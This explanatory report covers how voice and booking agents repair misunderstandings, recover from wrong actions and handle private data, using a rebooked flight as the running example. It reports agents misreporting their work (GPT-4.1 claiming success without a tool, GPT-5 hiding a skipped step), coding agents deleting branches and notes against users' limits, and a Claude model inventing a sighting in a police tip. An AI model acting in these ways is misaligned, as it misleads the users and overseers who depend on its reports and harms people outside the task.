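In a study published in 2019, a University of Washington team gave Amazon Echo Dot speakers to ten families, all of whom had communication breakdowns with Alexa, the speaker's voice assistant. Erin Beneteau, a speech-language pathologist on the team, explains in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let’s Work on Your Communication Skills* that neutral replies such as "hmmm…I'm not sure" gave families no clue about what had gone wrong. They could learn more when Alexa acted on its misunderstanding.

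In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang recorded replies that revealed what had gone wrong and replies that didn't, in the homes of 15 older adults over four weeks. One participant asked about Joe Biden's family and got a description of the Mayaro virus, which showed that Alexa had misheard the name. Another tried to silence a medicine reminder by saying "I took my medicine", and Alexa replied, "Sorry, I don't know that." The researchers classed this as a failure to recognise what the person wanted, but Alexa's reply would have fitted a mishearing equally well.

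About a quarter of the 2,552 exchanges contained an error. In 32% of the errors, Alexa failed to recognise the person's intent, and in 21% the request was beyond its abilities. Only 6% came from mishearing a word. People usually tried again, and did so even after 54 of the 130 requests that Alexa could not handle. The next attempt fixed only about a quarter of all errors, and this did not improve over the month. People may still change their tactics with practice, as the nine families followed for five weeks in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid* (Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues, 2022) relied less on repetition as time went on.

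An agent that buys tickets should let the traveller catch its mistakes by saying what it heard before it acts, rather than by acting on them, as Alexa did with the virus. Beneteau suggests that Alexa should repeat a request back when it is less than 60% certain. This would miss cases where the agent is confident and wrong, which could easily happen with "fifth". The agent should therefore repeat the date it heard for a ticket, however certain it is.

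### How a repair works

A repair has four steps:

1. **Noticing.** The agent or the user realises that something has gone wrong.
2. **Locating the trouble.** They work out which part of the request failed. If the agent has everything except the date, the traveller should not have to repeat the whole request.
3. **Proposing a correction.** One of them offers a replacement, such as "the fifteenth".
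4. **Confirming it.** The other shows that the replacement has arrived correctly.

People usually prefer to correct their own words, even when someone else points out the problem, so an agent can help a lot just by identifying the word that caused it. Kontogiorgos (2023) argues in *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* that people probably get more from the cause of a failure than from a probability. For example, a traveller who is told "I'm 62% sure of the date" has to guess what to do, while one who is told "an announcement drowned out the date" knows to repeat it.

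The agent has several ways to check the date:

| Method | What the agent could say | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Did you say Thursday the fifth?" | The agent waits for an answer | It adds a turn, which becomes tiresome |
| Implicit confirmation | "I'm looking for flights back on Thursday the fifth." | It adds no turn if the date is right | The traveller has to be listening and object |
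| Options | "Is that Thursday the fifth or Sunday the fifteenth?" | A short answer settles it | The right answer may be missing |
| Explanation | "I heard 'fiftieth', which isn't a date. Which day do you want?" | The traveller knows what to correct | The agent has to know what went wrong |
| Handover | "I can't get this date right. Would you like to speak to the airline?" | A person can handle unusual problems | The traveller may have to wait |

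Implicit confirmation suits a search, which the agent can easily run again. But silence is weak evidence of agreement. In Mahmood's study, people showed no sign of noticing about one in five breakdowns. Implicit confirmation therefore can't replace the approval request before a payment.

### Which repairs people prefer

In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) showed 203 people pairs of scripted text chats about banking, shopping or travel and asked which chatbot they preferred. In the banking script, a customer wanted to add a daughter to a credit card, but the chatbot took this as a request to add a new card. It then used one of eight strategies: asking for explicit confirmation, offering options, handing over to a person, answering with its best guess, asking the customer to try again, or giving one of three kinds of explanation based on the customer's words.

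The researchers ranked the strategies with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength that best fits all the choices:

chance of preferring A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A strategy with twice the strength of another should win two comparisons out of three.

Offering options did better than every other strategy. People found the options quick and liked being able to choose "none of the above". An explanation that highlighted the words the chatbot did not understand came second. Explicit confirmation did no better than asking the customer to try again or answering with a best guess. Some people found confirmation polite and careful, but others resented the extra turn. Handover ranked last when the customer's second attempt worked and second when that attempt failed.

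These results show which strategies people like but not which ones work, because the customer typed the same improved request in every script and the researchers decided whether it succeeded. A wrong guess also had no consequences for the participants, which may explain why confirmation did so poorly. Implicit confirmation was not among the eight strategies. On a phone, buttons for the two dates would be convenient, but a spoken list of options has to stay short.

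### What newer agents do

Language models cope with a wider range of wording than the chatbots of 2019, but a voice agent still has to get the details right. In the retail, airline and telecom tests described earlier, from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), speech models completed at most 38% of tasks under realistic conditions, while the text model GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks. The voice agents had instructions to ask callers to spell names, email addresses and booking numbers, and to ask again if identification failed. Even so, a review of 91 failed conversations traced 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent and the rest to the simulated caller. In one conversation, the agent answered "Sure, take your time" when the caller had said "Give me a moment" to someone else.

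*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer systems on simulated calls about topics such as banking and travel. The best completed 49% of tasks on a single attempt. The tasks differ from those in τ-Voice, so the two sets of scores can't show how much voice agents have improved. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists even newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0, which may do better.

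A completed task doesn't show how well an agent repairs misunderstandings, because the agent may not have misunderstood anything. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) comes closer to testing this by using recordings of people who correct themselves mid-sentence, as a traveller might by saying "the fifth, no, the fifteenth".

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested whether in-car assistants can detect ambiguous or impossible requests. A language model played the driver and exchanged typed messages with the assistant, so mishearing could not cause failures. The assistant had 58 tools and 19 rules to follow. In 50 tasks, the request was ambiguous, and the assistant had to work out the meaning from stored information, such as the driver's preferences, or ask the driver. In another 90, the researchers had removed a tool, a setting or a piece of data that the assistant needed, and it had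 to say that it could not do what the driver wanted.

Each model tried each task three times. The table shows the share of tasks it solved every time.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Ambiguous requests | Impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 42% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 22% | 31% |

GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36% every time, so for about a third of them, success depended on the attempt. Kirmayr and colleagues examined tasks with inconsistent results and found that in about 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous requests, it acted on a guess or asked the driver before checking the information it already had. On impossible requests, GPT-4.1 often reported success for actions it had no tool to perform. GPT-5 more often hid that it had skipped a required step, such as checking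 the weather before opening the sunroof.

Current models are more capable, so these rates may be out of date. Mistakes by the simulated driver also caused some of the failures. The benchmark counts an unnecessary question as a failure, which makes sense when a driver should be watching the road. But an unnecessary question is a much smaller problem than failing to ask a necessary one when a wrong ticket costs $200 to undo.

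### "Fifteenth", "fiftieth" or "fifth"

Suppose the new outbound flight leaves on Tuesday the third, and the traveller's calendar shows a meeting at the destination on the twelfth. How the misunderstanding is repaired depends on which word the agent mistakenly hears.

| Step | The agent hears "fiftieth" | The agent hears "fifth" |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | No month has fifty days, so the software rejects the date | The date is possible, but it falls before the meeting |
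| Locating the trouble | Only the date is wrong | Only the date is in doubt |
| Proposing a correction | "I heard 'fiftieth', which isn't a date. Did you mean Sunday the fifteenth?" | "Is your return Thursday the fifth or Sunday the fifteenth? You have a meeting there on the twelfth." |
| Confirming it | "Sunday the fifteenth. I'll look for flights and check with you before I pay." | "Sunday the fifteenth. I'll look for flights and check with you before I pay." |

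Without the calendar, the agent would have no reason to doubt "fifth". The traveller's best protection would then be hearing the agent say, "I'm looking for flights back on Thursday the fifth". The weekday helps because a traveller who expects "fifteenth" may well hear it in a noisy terminal, but "Thursday" is much harder to mistake for "Sunday".

If an agent hears "the fifteenth" as "the fifth" and the traveller corrects it, the agent may mishear the date again. Asking the traveller to repeat the date risks the same mistake, so the agent should ask for it in a different form, such as "Which day of the week is that?" If that also fails, it can show both dates as buttons on the traveller's phone. It should also discard any flights it found for the fifth, so that none of them reappears at payment. If it has already bought a ticket, the traveller also needs help undoing the purchase.

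This repair is only an illustration and has not been tested. A company could test it by playing recordings of similar-sounding dates over terminal noise and counting how many wrong dates reach the payment request. The recordings should include a wide range of voices, since speech recognisers work better for some speakers than for others.

### Which failures cost trust

Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about failures they remembered and surveyed 268 regular users of voice assistants. Each survey respondent read 12 short scenarios, one for each type of failure, and imagined that their own assistant had made the mistake. They rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the assistant was capable, that its makers had designed it to satisfy users' commands, and that it would not cause harm. The table shows the first two ratings for seven of the failures.

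| Failure | Capable | Designed to satisfy commands |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a reasonable meaning that the user had not intended | 63 | 68 |
| Started up when nobody had called it | 58 | 64 |
| Failed because of background noise | 49 | 58 |
| Gave wrong information | 44 | 54 |
| Misheard a word | 42 | 51 |
| Did not respond when called | 41 | 47 |
| Kept listening after the request had ended | 39 | 47 |

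People judged failures that wasted their time most harshly. They forgave ambiguity most easily, often because they blamed their own wording. Wrong information most reduced their confidence that the assistant would not cause harm.

A company that fixed problems in order of lost trust would start with the assistant that keeps listening, which delays the user by a few seconds, and fix ambiguity last. Yet ambiguity about whether $300 includes the refund could leave the traveller with the wrong flight.

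After each scenario, people also rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the assistant with three later tasks. The averages were 3.3 for playing a song, 2.3 for texting a coworker and 1.6 for transferring money. The less capable the assistant seemed, the less people trusted it with any of these tasks, so the failures at the bottom of the table probably also reduced trust on later tasks the most. But the survey did not include the same ratings without a failure, and many people might refuse to let a voice assistant transfer money even if it had never made a mistake.

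In the interviews, people described avoiding a task for a while after it failed and then trying it again. One saw the wrong name come up when making a call, dialled by hand the next few times, and then went back to using voice. In the meantime, people kept using the assistant for easy tasks such as playing music, which helped to restore their trust, although success at those tasks is little evidence that the assistant will now call the right person.

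### Apologies, explanations and promises

An agent can also try to win back trust directly. Baughan and colleagues cite research in which assistants seemed more intelligent and likeable when they accepted blame and apologised than when they shifted it. In another study they cite, people thought better of an assistant that corrected its own mistake, but worse of one that offered a correction when nothing was wrong.

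Apologies differ in how much they tell the user. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compares rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. If an agent mishears a date, a rote apology might be "Sorry about that", and an empathic one "I'm sorry, I know you're already having a stressful day". An explanatory apology might be "Sorry, I heard 'fifth' when you said 'fifteenth'". Only the explanatory apology tells the user what to watch for next time. The explanation has to be true, so the agent should blame background noise only if the recording contains some.

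A promise goes further, because it concerns what the agent will do in future. No speech recogniser can guarantee that a mistake "won't happen again", but the company can build software that keeps a promise such as "From now on, I'll say the weekday with every date", and the traveller can check that it does.

The main objection to trust repair is that it can work without making the agent any better. After an apology, a speech recogniser will still get dates wrong just as often. *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search* (Omodara, 2025) studied apologies, compensation and explanations from a financial chatbot. A model that used people's personality traits predicted the most effective type of repair with 73% accuracy. A company could use such a model to choose the response most likely to persuade each customer to trust a chatbot that keeps making the same mistakes.

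There is still a case for repairing trust, since people may give up on a reliable agent after one bad booking. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) studies how to repair trust but also argues against maximising it.

A company could test whether a repair makes people better at judging the agent's work. It could let the agent make a mistake, then give half the users an apology and the other half an explanation. Both groups would then review several more bookings, some of them wrong. If the apology group accepts more of both the right and the wrong bookings, the apology has only made people less careful.

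## Stopping an agent and recovering from its actions

Once the agent has bought the wrong ticket, the traveller needs to recover from the purchase as well as clear up the misunderstanding. Recovery means stopping the action, finding out what it changed and restoring a known state. An agent can handle one of these steps and fail at the next. For example, it might stop at once but leave the traveller unsure whether it has paid.

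### Thirty public reports about coding agents

Software developers provide much of the evidence on failed recoveries, because they report problems in public and often attach logs. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The coding agent was Claude Code in 14 episodes, OpenAI's Codex in 12 and Google's Gemini CLI in four.

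Yan found 16 reports in a small initial search and 1,161 in a wider one. A script ranked the 1,161 by whether they mentioned a serious action, a limit that the user expected, and an attempt to step in or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new reports. To qualify, a report had to show what the user wanted, what limit they expected, and an action with real consequences. It also had to show that the agent apparently crossed the limit or that a stop or recovery feature failed. Twenty-eight reports qualified, one of which contained three people's accounts.

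The counts describe these 30 episodes and are not rates. The ranking favoured well-documented incidents, some episodes share the same fault, and each new batch of 30 reports still revealed new kinds of fault. Yan classified every episode alone, with an AI assistant proposing categories, and did not do a planned second pass to check for consistency.

For each episode, Yan compared the limit the person relied on with what the software enforced. The flight examples in the table are hypothetical.

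| Gap | Episodes | Example from the reports | A similar gap for the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control works as built, but the person can't see what it covers | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's project permissions for three days | "Ask before paying" covers the saved card but not the traveller's airline credit |
| Unseen capability: the person doesn't know the agent can do something | 5 | The email address a user signed in with appeared in ten saved code changes | The agent can also cancel the return flight |
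| Instruction mistaken for an enforced rule | 5 | A user asked to see old notes before the agent deleted them, and it deleted thousands of current ones | "Never book before seven" is only text that the model reads |
| Broken control | 3 | A schedule limited to 17 runs started 116, by the user's count | A $300 spending limit is on, but a $340 payment goes through |

More reliable controls would have prevented only the three failures in the last row. In most of the others, the software worked as designed, but the user could not see that its behavior differed from what they expected.

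Nobody reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed while the action was running, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. Selection probably explains part of this, because Yan included only actions with real consequences, and someone who spots a dangerous command and refuses it has little to report. But most of these people were experienced developers who could check logs and version histories, and a traveller with a phone has much less chance of noticing early.

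### Safeguards that misled people

A Gemini CLI user wrote rules to stop the agent from ever deleting a Git branch (a separate line of work in a project's version history) or running other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the software had loaded the rules but did not apply them to commands the agent ran in the shell, the text interface for controlling a computer. The user recovered the branch from a remote copy. Without that copy, any work saved only on the user's computer would have disappeared.

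Attempting a forbidden action on something harmless is a better test of a rule than checking a list of active rules, which shows only that the software has loaded them. For example, the maker of an AI travel agent with a $300 payment limit could try a $301 payment to a dummy airline and confirm that the payment software refuses it.

Controls can also work as designed and still not protect the user. One Claude Code user relied on a documented feature to keep safety rules in the project folders they applied to. Claude Code loaded these rules only when it opened a file with its dedicated reading tool, but in automatic mode it was instructed to prefer shell commands. It therefore edited files without loading the rules, and one command put an invisible stray character into a text file. The user noticed days later, when the version-control software stopped treating the file as text. By then the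 damaged file had reached the backups, so restoring from backup brought the damage back. Backups help only if the user can tell which copy predates the damage, and that requires a complete log of changes.

In the best-documented episode, when people resumed an interrupted task in Codex's desktop app, the history on screen could jump back to an older point, although the later work was still on disk. They risked redoing work they had finished. This happened because the app had stored a usage figure as a decimal, 82.0, which the code that read the saved records could not interpret. The code skipped that record and reused a number that already belonged to another record, and the displayed history stopped advancing. Yan confirmed this in Codex's public source code. The project adopted a fix on 2 September 2026, but it does not repair histories that are already stuck, so affected users edited the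 saved files by hand.

If a similar fault reopened the app at "Choose a flight" after the agent had paid, the traveller might reasonably choose a flight again and pay a second fare.

### What a stop leaves behind

People intervened and fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed to contain it in another eight. Nobody tried to intervene in five, and the outcome is unknown in three. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its edits without checking whether the command would destroy unsaved work. In a Codex case, one part of the software showed an error for a change that another part had already completed. The error prompted a retry, which created duplicate work.

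Hidden controls can also block actions that users want. Some users of Codex's desktop app had chosen full access and turned off approval requests, but the software still rejected deletions they had authorised because a hidden setting for each task overrode the visible one. The only reason it gave was "blocked by policy", and with approval requests turned off, the users had no way to approve the deletions.

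Yan proposes three requirements: show where a permission applies, make the result of stopping visible, and state what a recovery restores. Yan presents them as ideas to test. A designer could turn them into this procedure:

1. When the user sets a limit, show what it covers, how long it lasts and whether software enforces it. "The payment system will refuse any charge above $300" describes an enforced limit. "I'll try to avoid early flights" describes an instruction that the model might misread.
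2. Check the limit again at the moment of the action, and record that the check ran. If the software can't tell whether the limit is working, it should refuse the action.
3. If a limit blocks something the user has requested, name the limit and let the user approve that one action.
4. When the user says "stop", start nothing new, including attempts to tidy up. Ask the airline or other service what happened to any request the agent has already sent.
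5. Report which actions finished, which ones the agent cancelled in time, and which are still uncertain. Keep this report visible until the uncertain ones are settled.
6. Before offering a "Continue" button, show which steps the agent would repeat.
7. Before restoring an earlier state, give its time and say separately what will happen to the conversation, the user's files and anything outside the product.

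If the traveller says "stop" while the agent is booking, a useful reply would be:

> "I've stopped. The airline has taken $284 for the 6:40 flight tomorrow. I hadn't emailed the hotel yet, so I've cancelled that message. I don't know whether the booking includes the suitcase, so I'm asking the airline now."

"Okay, stopping!" is quicker to say, but the traveller can't tell from it whether the agent has bought the ticket.

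### Reversible and irreversible actions

How much a late "stop" can achieve depends on the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies agents' actions by how far they can be undone. An action is reversible if there is a second action that cancels it exactly:

action, then its reverse = no change

Many actions cannot be exactly reversed but can be compensated for, meaning that another action repairs some of the effect. The approach comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described "sagas", which divide a long task into steps and pair each step with a compensating one. If the task fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

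| Kind of action | Example | What remains after undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing outside the agent | Searching for fares | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Saving a draft email to the hotel | Nothing, once the agent deletes the draft |
| Open to compensation | Buying the $284 ticket | Cancelling returns $84, so the traveller has lost $200 |
| Neither | Sending a false arrival time that leads the hotel to give the room to another guest | The traveller has no room tonight |

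An action can become harder to undo as time passes. If an agent sends a hotel the wrong email, a correction two minutes later may prevent any harm, but two hours later the room may be gone. The agent should therefore track the deadline for undoing each action and what undoing it would take.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail. The airline might reject the cancellation, or accept it but not send the refund. The paper also covers requests that get no clear answer. For example, if the connection drops during a payment, paying again may buy a second ticket. The agent should check whether the airline has a booking before trying again.

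Payment services often guard against duplicates by ignoring any request whose reference number they have already received. This safeguard can fail when a language model writes the requests, because it may give a repeated request a new number. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, crashes, restarts from a saved state and tries the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate transfer. Ordinary software, not the model, should therefore create the number and store it where a restart won't erase it.

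### Tests of undo and checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that makes one each time the model decides what to do next. Each checkpoint contains the model's working conversation and the files in its workspace. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the conversation and files, adds the note and lets the agent try again.

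The researchers compared this with simply carrying on, using GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind, but the conversation stays as it is | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |
| AgentRewind, but the files stay as they are | 43.9% |

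Rewinding the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then worked from a history that no longer matched the files. An AI travel agent would face the same mismatch if its maker returned the conversation to the moment before a payment, because the airline would still have the money. AgentRewind restores only the files in its workspace, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services.

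Within those limits, restoring an earlier state can succeed where a repair fails. In one task, a program overwrote six deliberately damaged image files that the agent was supposed to preserve. An agent that carried on from there made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. AgentRewind recovered the originals by returning to the point before the program ran.

The tests favoured the method by telling the agent, after each attempt, the first requirement it had failed. A booking agent may not learn of a mistake until the traveller complains. The gain was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Most runs that were already stuck stayed stuck even with AgentRewind, which rescued 30% of 50 such runs, compared with 8% when the agent simply carried on.

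Other systems try to undo a wider range of actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM, from 2025, writes compensating actions while it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that works back through a list of completed actions. *POLAR* criticises both because nobody can inspect the recovery steps until the agent has acted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews Planarian, which combines saved copies of local files with compensating actions for remote changes. Recovery works only if those compensating actions exist and succeed.

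Undoing one agent's actions can also undo another's. *ACRFence* cites public bug reports in which the undo feature of Cursor, a coding tool, reverted the work of unrelated agents. If one agent is rebooking a flight while another arranges dinner, undoing the flight change shouldn't cancel the dinner reservation.

Ways to recover from an agent's actions are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found some way of rolling back in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to undo effects on the outside world, such as payments.

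### A false tip to the police

Unlike the traveller, people who receive an agent's messages usually can't tell it to stop, and they may not know that an agent wrote the messages. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

A Claude model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. In its tip to the police, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description, and it left the contact fields empty.

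Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

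Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That describes the outcome fairly, but the spam marking on the police website prevented a worse one. Yan records the harm an action could have caused separately from the harm it did cause. The distinction is useful here because the tip could have wasted detectives' time or misled a grieving family, and nothing on Anthropic's side stopped it.

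Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built software that blocked all the reported cases when tested on them. Both measures aim to prevent mistakes like this one. To recover from one, a company also needs a record of everything its agents send to outsiders, and a person or system to check it far more often than every two months. Agents should leave a working contact address so that recipients can ask about messages they doubt.

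The recipient also needs to hear quickly. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review, nine days after the discovery. The police could have found and discarded the tip using only its text and submission time, so a company could send those first and explain the cause later.

### Recovering from the wrong flight

Suppose the traveller chooses tonight's flight from the city's other airport, for $296. The agent instead pays $284 for tomorrow's 6:40 flight and emails the hotel to say the traveller will arrive at nine in the morning. The traveller hears "The airline has confirmed your seat for 6:40 tomorrow" and says, "Stop, that's the wrong one."

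The agent should first check the airline's records, because its own may be out of date. If the airline shows a single ticket for the 6:40, tonight's flight still has seats and the hotel hasn't replied, the agent could say:

> "I've stopped. You chose tonight's flight, but I paid $284 for tomorrow's 6:40 flight. Tonight's flight still has seats at $296. Cancelling tomorrow's flight would refund only $84, so switching would bring your total to $496. I also told the hotel you'd arrive tomorrow, so it may give away tonight's room. Shall I ask it to keep the room while you decide?"

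This script is an untested illustration. It ends with the hotel because that problem is urgent and asking the hotel to wait costs nothing. The agent asks before contacting the hotel because the traveller has just told it to stop and may prefer to make the call themselves.

A worse reply would be:

> "So sorry about that! I've undone the booking, and everything is back to normal."

The agent has spent $200 of the traveller's money without asking. The traveller now has no flight, and the hotel still expects them tomorrow.

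If the traveller decides to switch, the order of the steps matters:

1. Phone the hotel, since an email may sit unread. Ask it to keep tonight's room and to ignore the earlier message.
2. Ask the traveller to approve the $296 payment. The request should also show the $496 total, which is well above the original $300 limit.
3. Buy tonight's seat, and confirm it with the airline, before cancelling the 6:40. If the agent cancelled first and tonight's last seat then sold, the traveller would have no flight. An exchange in one step would be better still, if the airline offers it.
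4. Cancel the 6:40. If the airline's site doesn't respond, check the booking before trying again.
5. Check that the airline shows only tonight's ticket and an $84 refund, and that the hotel expects the traveller tonight.

The agent should then give the traveller a short record of the flight they chose, the flight it bought and the $200 lost, so they can claim the money from the agent's maker. If the hotel has already given the room away, the agent can't get it back. It should tell the traveller this before they leave for the other airport, and offer to look for another room.

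## Telling users what the agent hears, stores and shares

To rebook one flight, the agent records the traveller's voice, reads emails and a calendar, pays with a saved card and gives the hotel an arrival time. The traveller may have allowed it to use those accounts without knowing where the data goes next.

| Data flow | What the traveller needs to know |
|---|---|
| Microphone | When it turns on and off, and whether it picks up other people |
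| Off the device | Whether the company receives the audio, a transcript or both |
| Human reviewers | Whether staff or contractors may listen to recordings or read conversations |
| Memory | What the agent keeps after the trip, for how long, and how to delete it |
| Connected accounts | Which emails and calendar entries it reads for this task |
| Other services | What the airline, the hotel and the payment company receive |
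| A new owner | What happens to all of this if someone buys the company |

A privacy policy may cover every row, but *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2022) points out that most people click through these policies without reading them.

### Wake words and accidental recordings

A smart speaker has to listen constantly to notice its wake word, such as "Alexa". Most speakers do this listening themselves and upload audio only after they detect the word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and found that it works like this:

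1. A small program on the speaker scores what it hears from 0 to 1, according to how certain it is of the wake word. A score above 0.57 counts as a match. While the speaker is playing music or handling a call, 0.43 is enough.
2. After a match, a light comes on and the speaker starts sending audio to Amazon, including about half a second from before the wake word.
3. A more powerful program on Amazon's servers checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, it tells the speaker to stop, but one or two seconds of audio have already left the home. If it makes the same mistake as the speaker, ten seconds or more can follow.

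A lower threshold catches more real requests but also causes more accidental activations. To count the accidental ones, the researchers played television shows, news and other recorded speech to 11 smart speakers. They left out cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander". The table covers the English wake words and 13 days of audio.

| Wake word | Accidental activations | Hours of audio per activation |
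|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 198 | 1.6 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 3.1 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 3.9 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 4.7 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 7.3 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 14 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 35 |

Typical causes of accidental activations were phrases that sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". For several wake words, the check on the company's servers also missed about half of these activations, although Microsoft's caught nearly all of Cortana's.

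A quiet home would have far fewer accidental activations than a room with the television always on. The researchers also played everything twice and counted any sound that set off a speaker at least once, which raises the totals. In 24 hours of dinner party recordings, probably the closest material to ordinary talk at home, speakers activated by accident once for "Alexa", seven times for Google's phrases and ten times for "Amazon". These speakers are at least six years old, so current rates may be quite different.

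On nearly all the speakers, the light reliably showed when audio was leaving the device. The exception was a Xiaomi speaker, which seemed to upload some near misses with its light off. A traveller whose phone is in a pocket can't see a light, so the flight agent should play one sound when the microphone turns on and another when it turns off. Starting with a button press would avoid wake-word accidents. But the agent might still record bystanders, such as airline staff the traveller turns to talk to, because an agent that listens while it speaks keeps the microphone open for the whole conversation.

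### What users of Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant had been told

In July 2019, *The Guardian* reported that contractors checking Siri's accuracy regularly heard medical details and couples having sex, often because Siri had started by accident. Apple had told users it might use Siri data to improve the service, but its consumer privacy documents did not explicitly mention that people would listen to recordings. Apple apologised that August and began asking users for permission first. Also in July 2019, the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that it had obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings and judged that 153 had begun without a wake phrase. The recordings were a leaked selection, so they can't be used to calculate how often Google Assistant starts by accident.

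These reports and later complaints led to legal cases.

| Assistant | What users had been told | What the case alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | They could delete their recordings | Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, and kept some transcripts after parents asked it to delete them | $25 million penalty in 2023 |
| Siri | It starts when someone says "Hey Siri" or presses a button | It recorded private conversations by accident, and Apple disclosed some of them to others | $95 million settlement, made public in January 2025 |
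| Google Assistant | It waits for a phrase such as "Hey Google" | It recorded people by accident, and Google used the recordings, including for advertising | $68 million settlement, announced in January 2026 |

US regulators brought the Alexa case, and users brought the other two. All three companies denied wrongdoing and settled before a trial, so the payments don't prove the allegations. The cases still show how a short privacy statement can mislead. "You can delete your recordings" suggests that the transcripts are deleted too, and "it waits for the wake word" doesn't mention that the assistant can be activated by accident.

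What a company tells users about an agent's handling of their data can also become outdated. Some Echo owners in the United States had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker turn speech into text itself. Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025, saying that new generative AI features relied on processing in its cloud. It emailed the people who used the setting, fewer than 0.03% of customers by its count, and told them that they could still choose not to have recordings saved after processing. But they could no longer talk to the speaker without sending Amazon the audio. Even before the change, the speaker had sent Amazon the text of their requests, which someone who had read only the setting's name might not have realised.

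### Information that suits one recipient but not another

An agent with access to the traveller's accounts could also reveal private information to the wrong person. Suppose tomorrow's calendar entry is "Clinic, 10:30". The traveller would want the agent to consider the appointment when choosing a flight, but not to mention it to the hotel.

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a standard called contextual integrity that accounts for this difference. Under it, information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow that must all fit those norms: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, such as confidentiality. If the agent gives the clinic time to the hotel, it sends the information to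 the wrong recipient, even though it was allowed to read the entry.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each a model combined with the software that runs it, on 936 tasks. The agents worked in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Booking, which contained both information they needed and information they should not pass on. In one task, an agent had to update a hiring manager about a job candidate, and it included details from the candidate's background check.

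On a single attempt, the share of tasks with at least one such leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not mean that an agent avoided leaks. The leak rate also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, a different agent program.

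The agents were best at protecting obviously sensitive details. On average, they leaked 17% of the credit card details they should have withheld, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. They leaked the most from calendars. An agent that protects the traveller's card number may therefore still tell the hotel about a clinic appointment.

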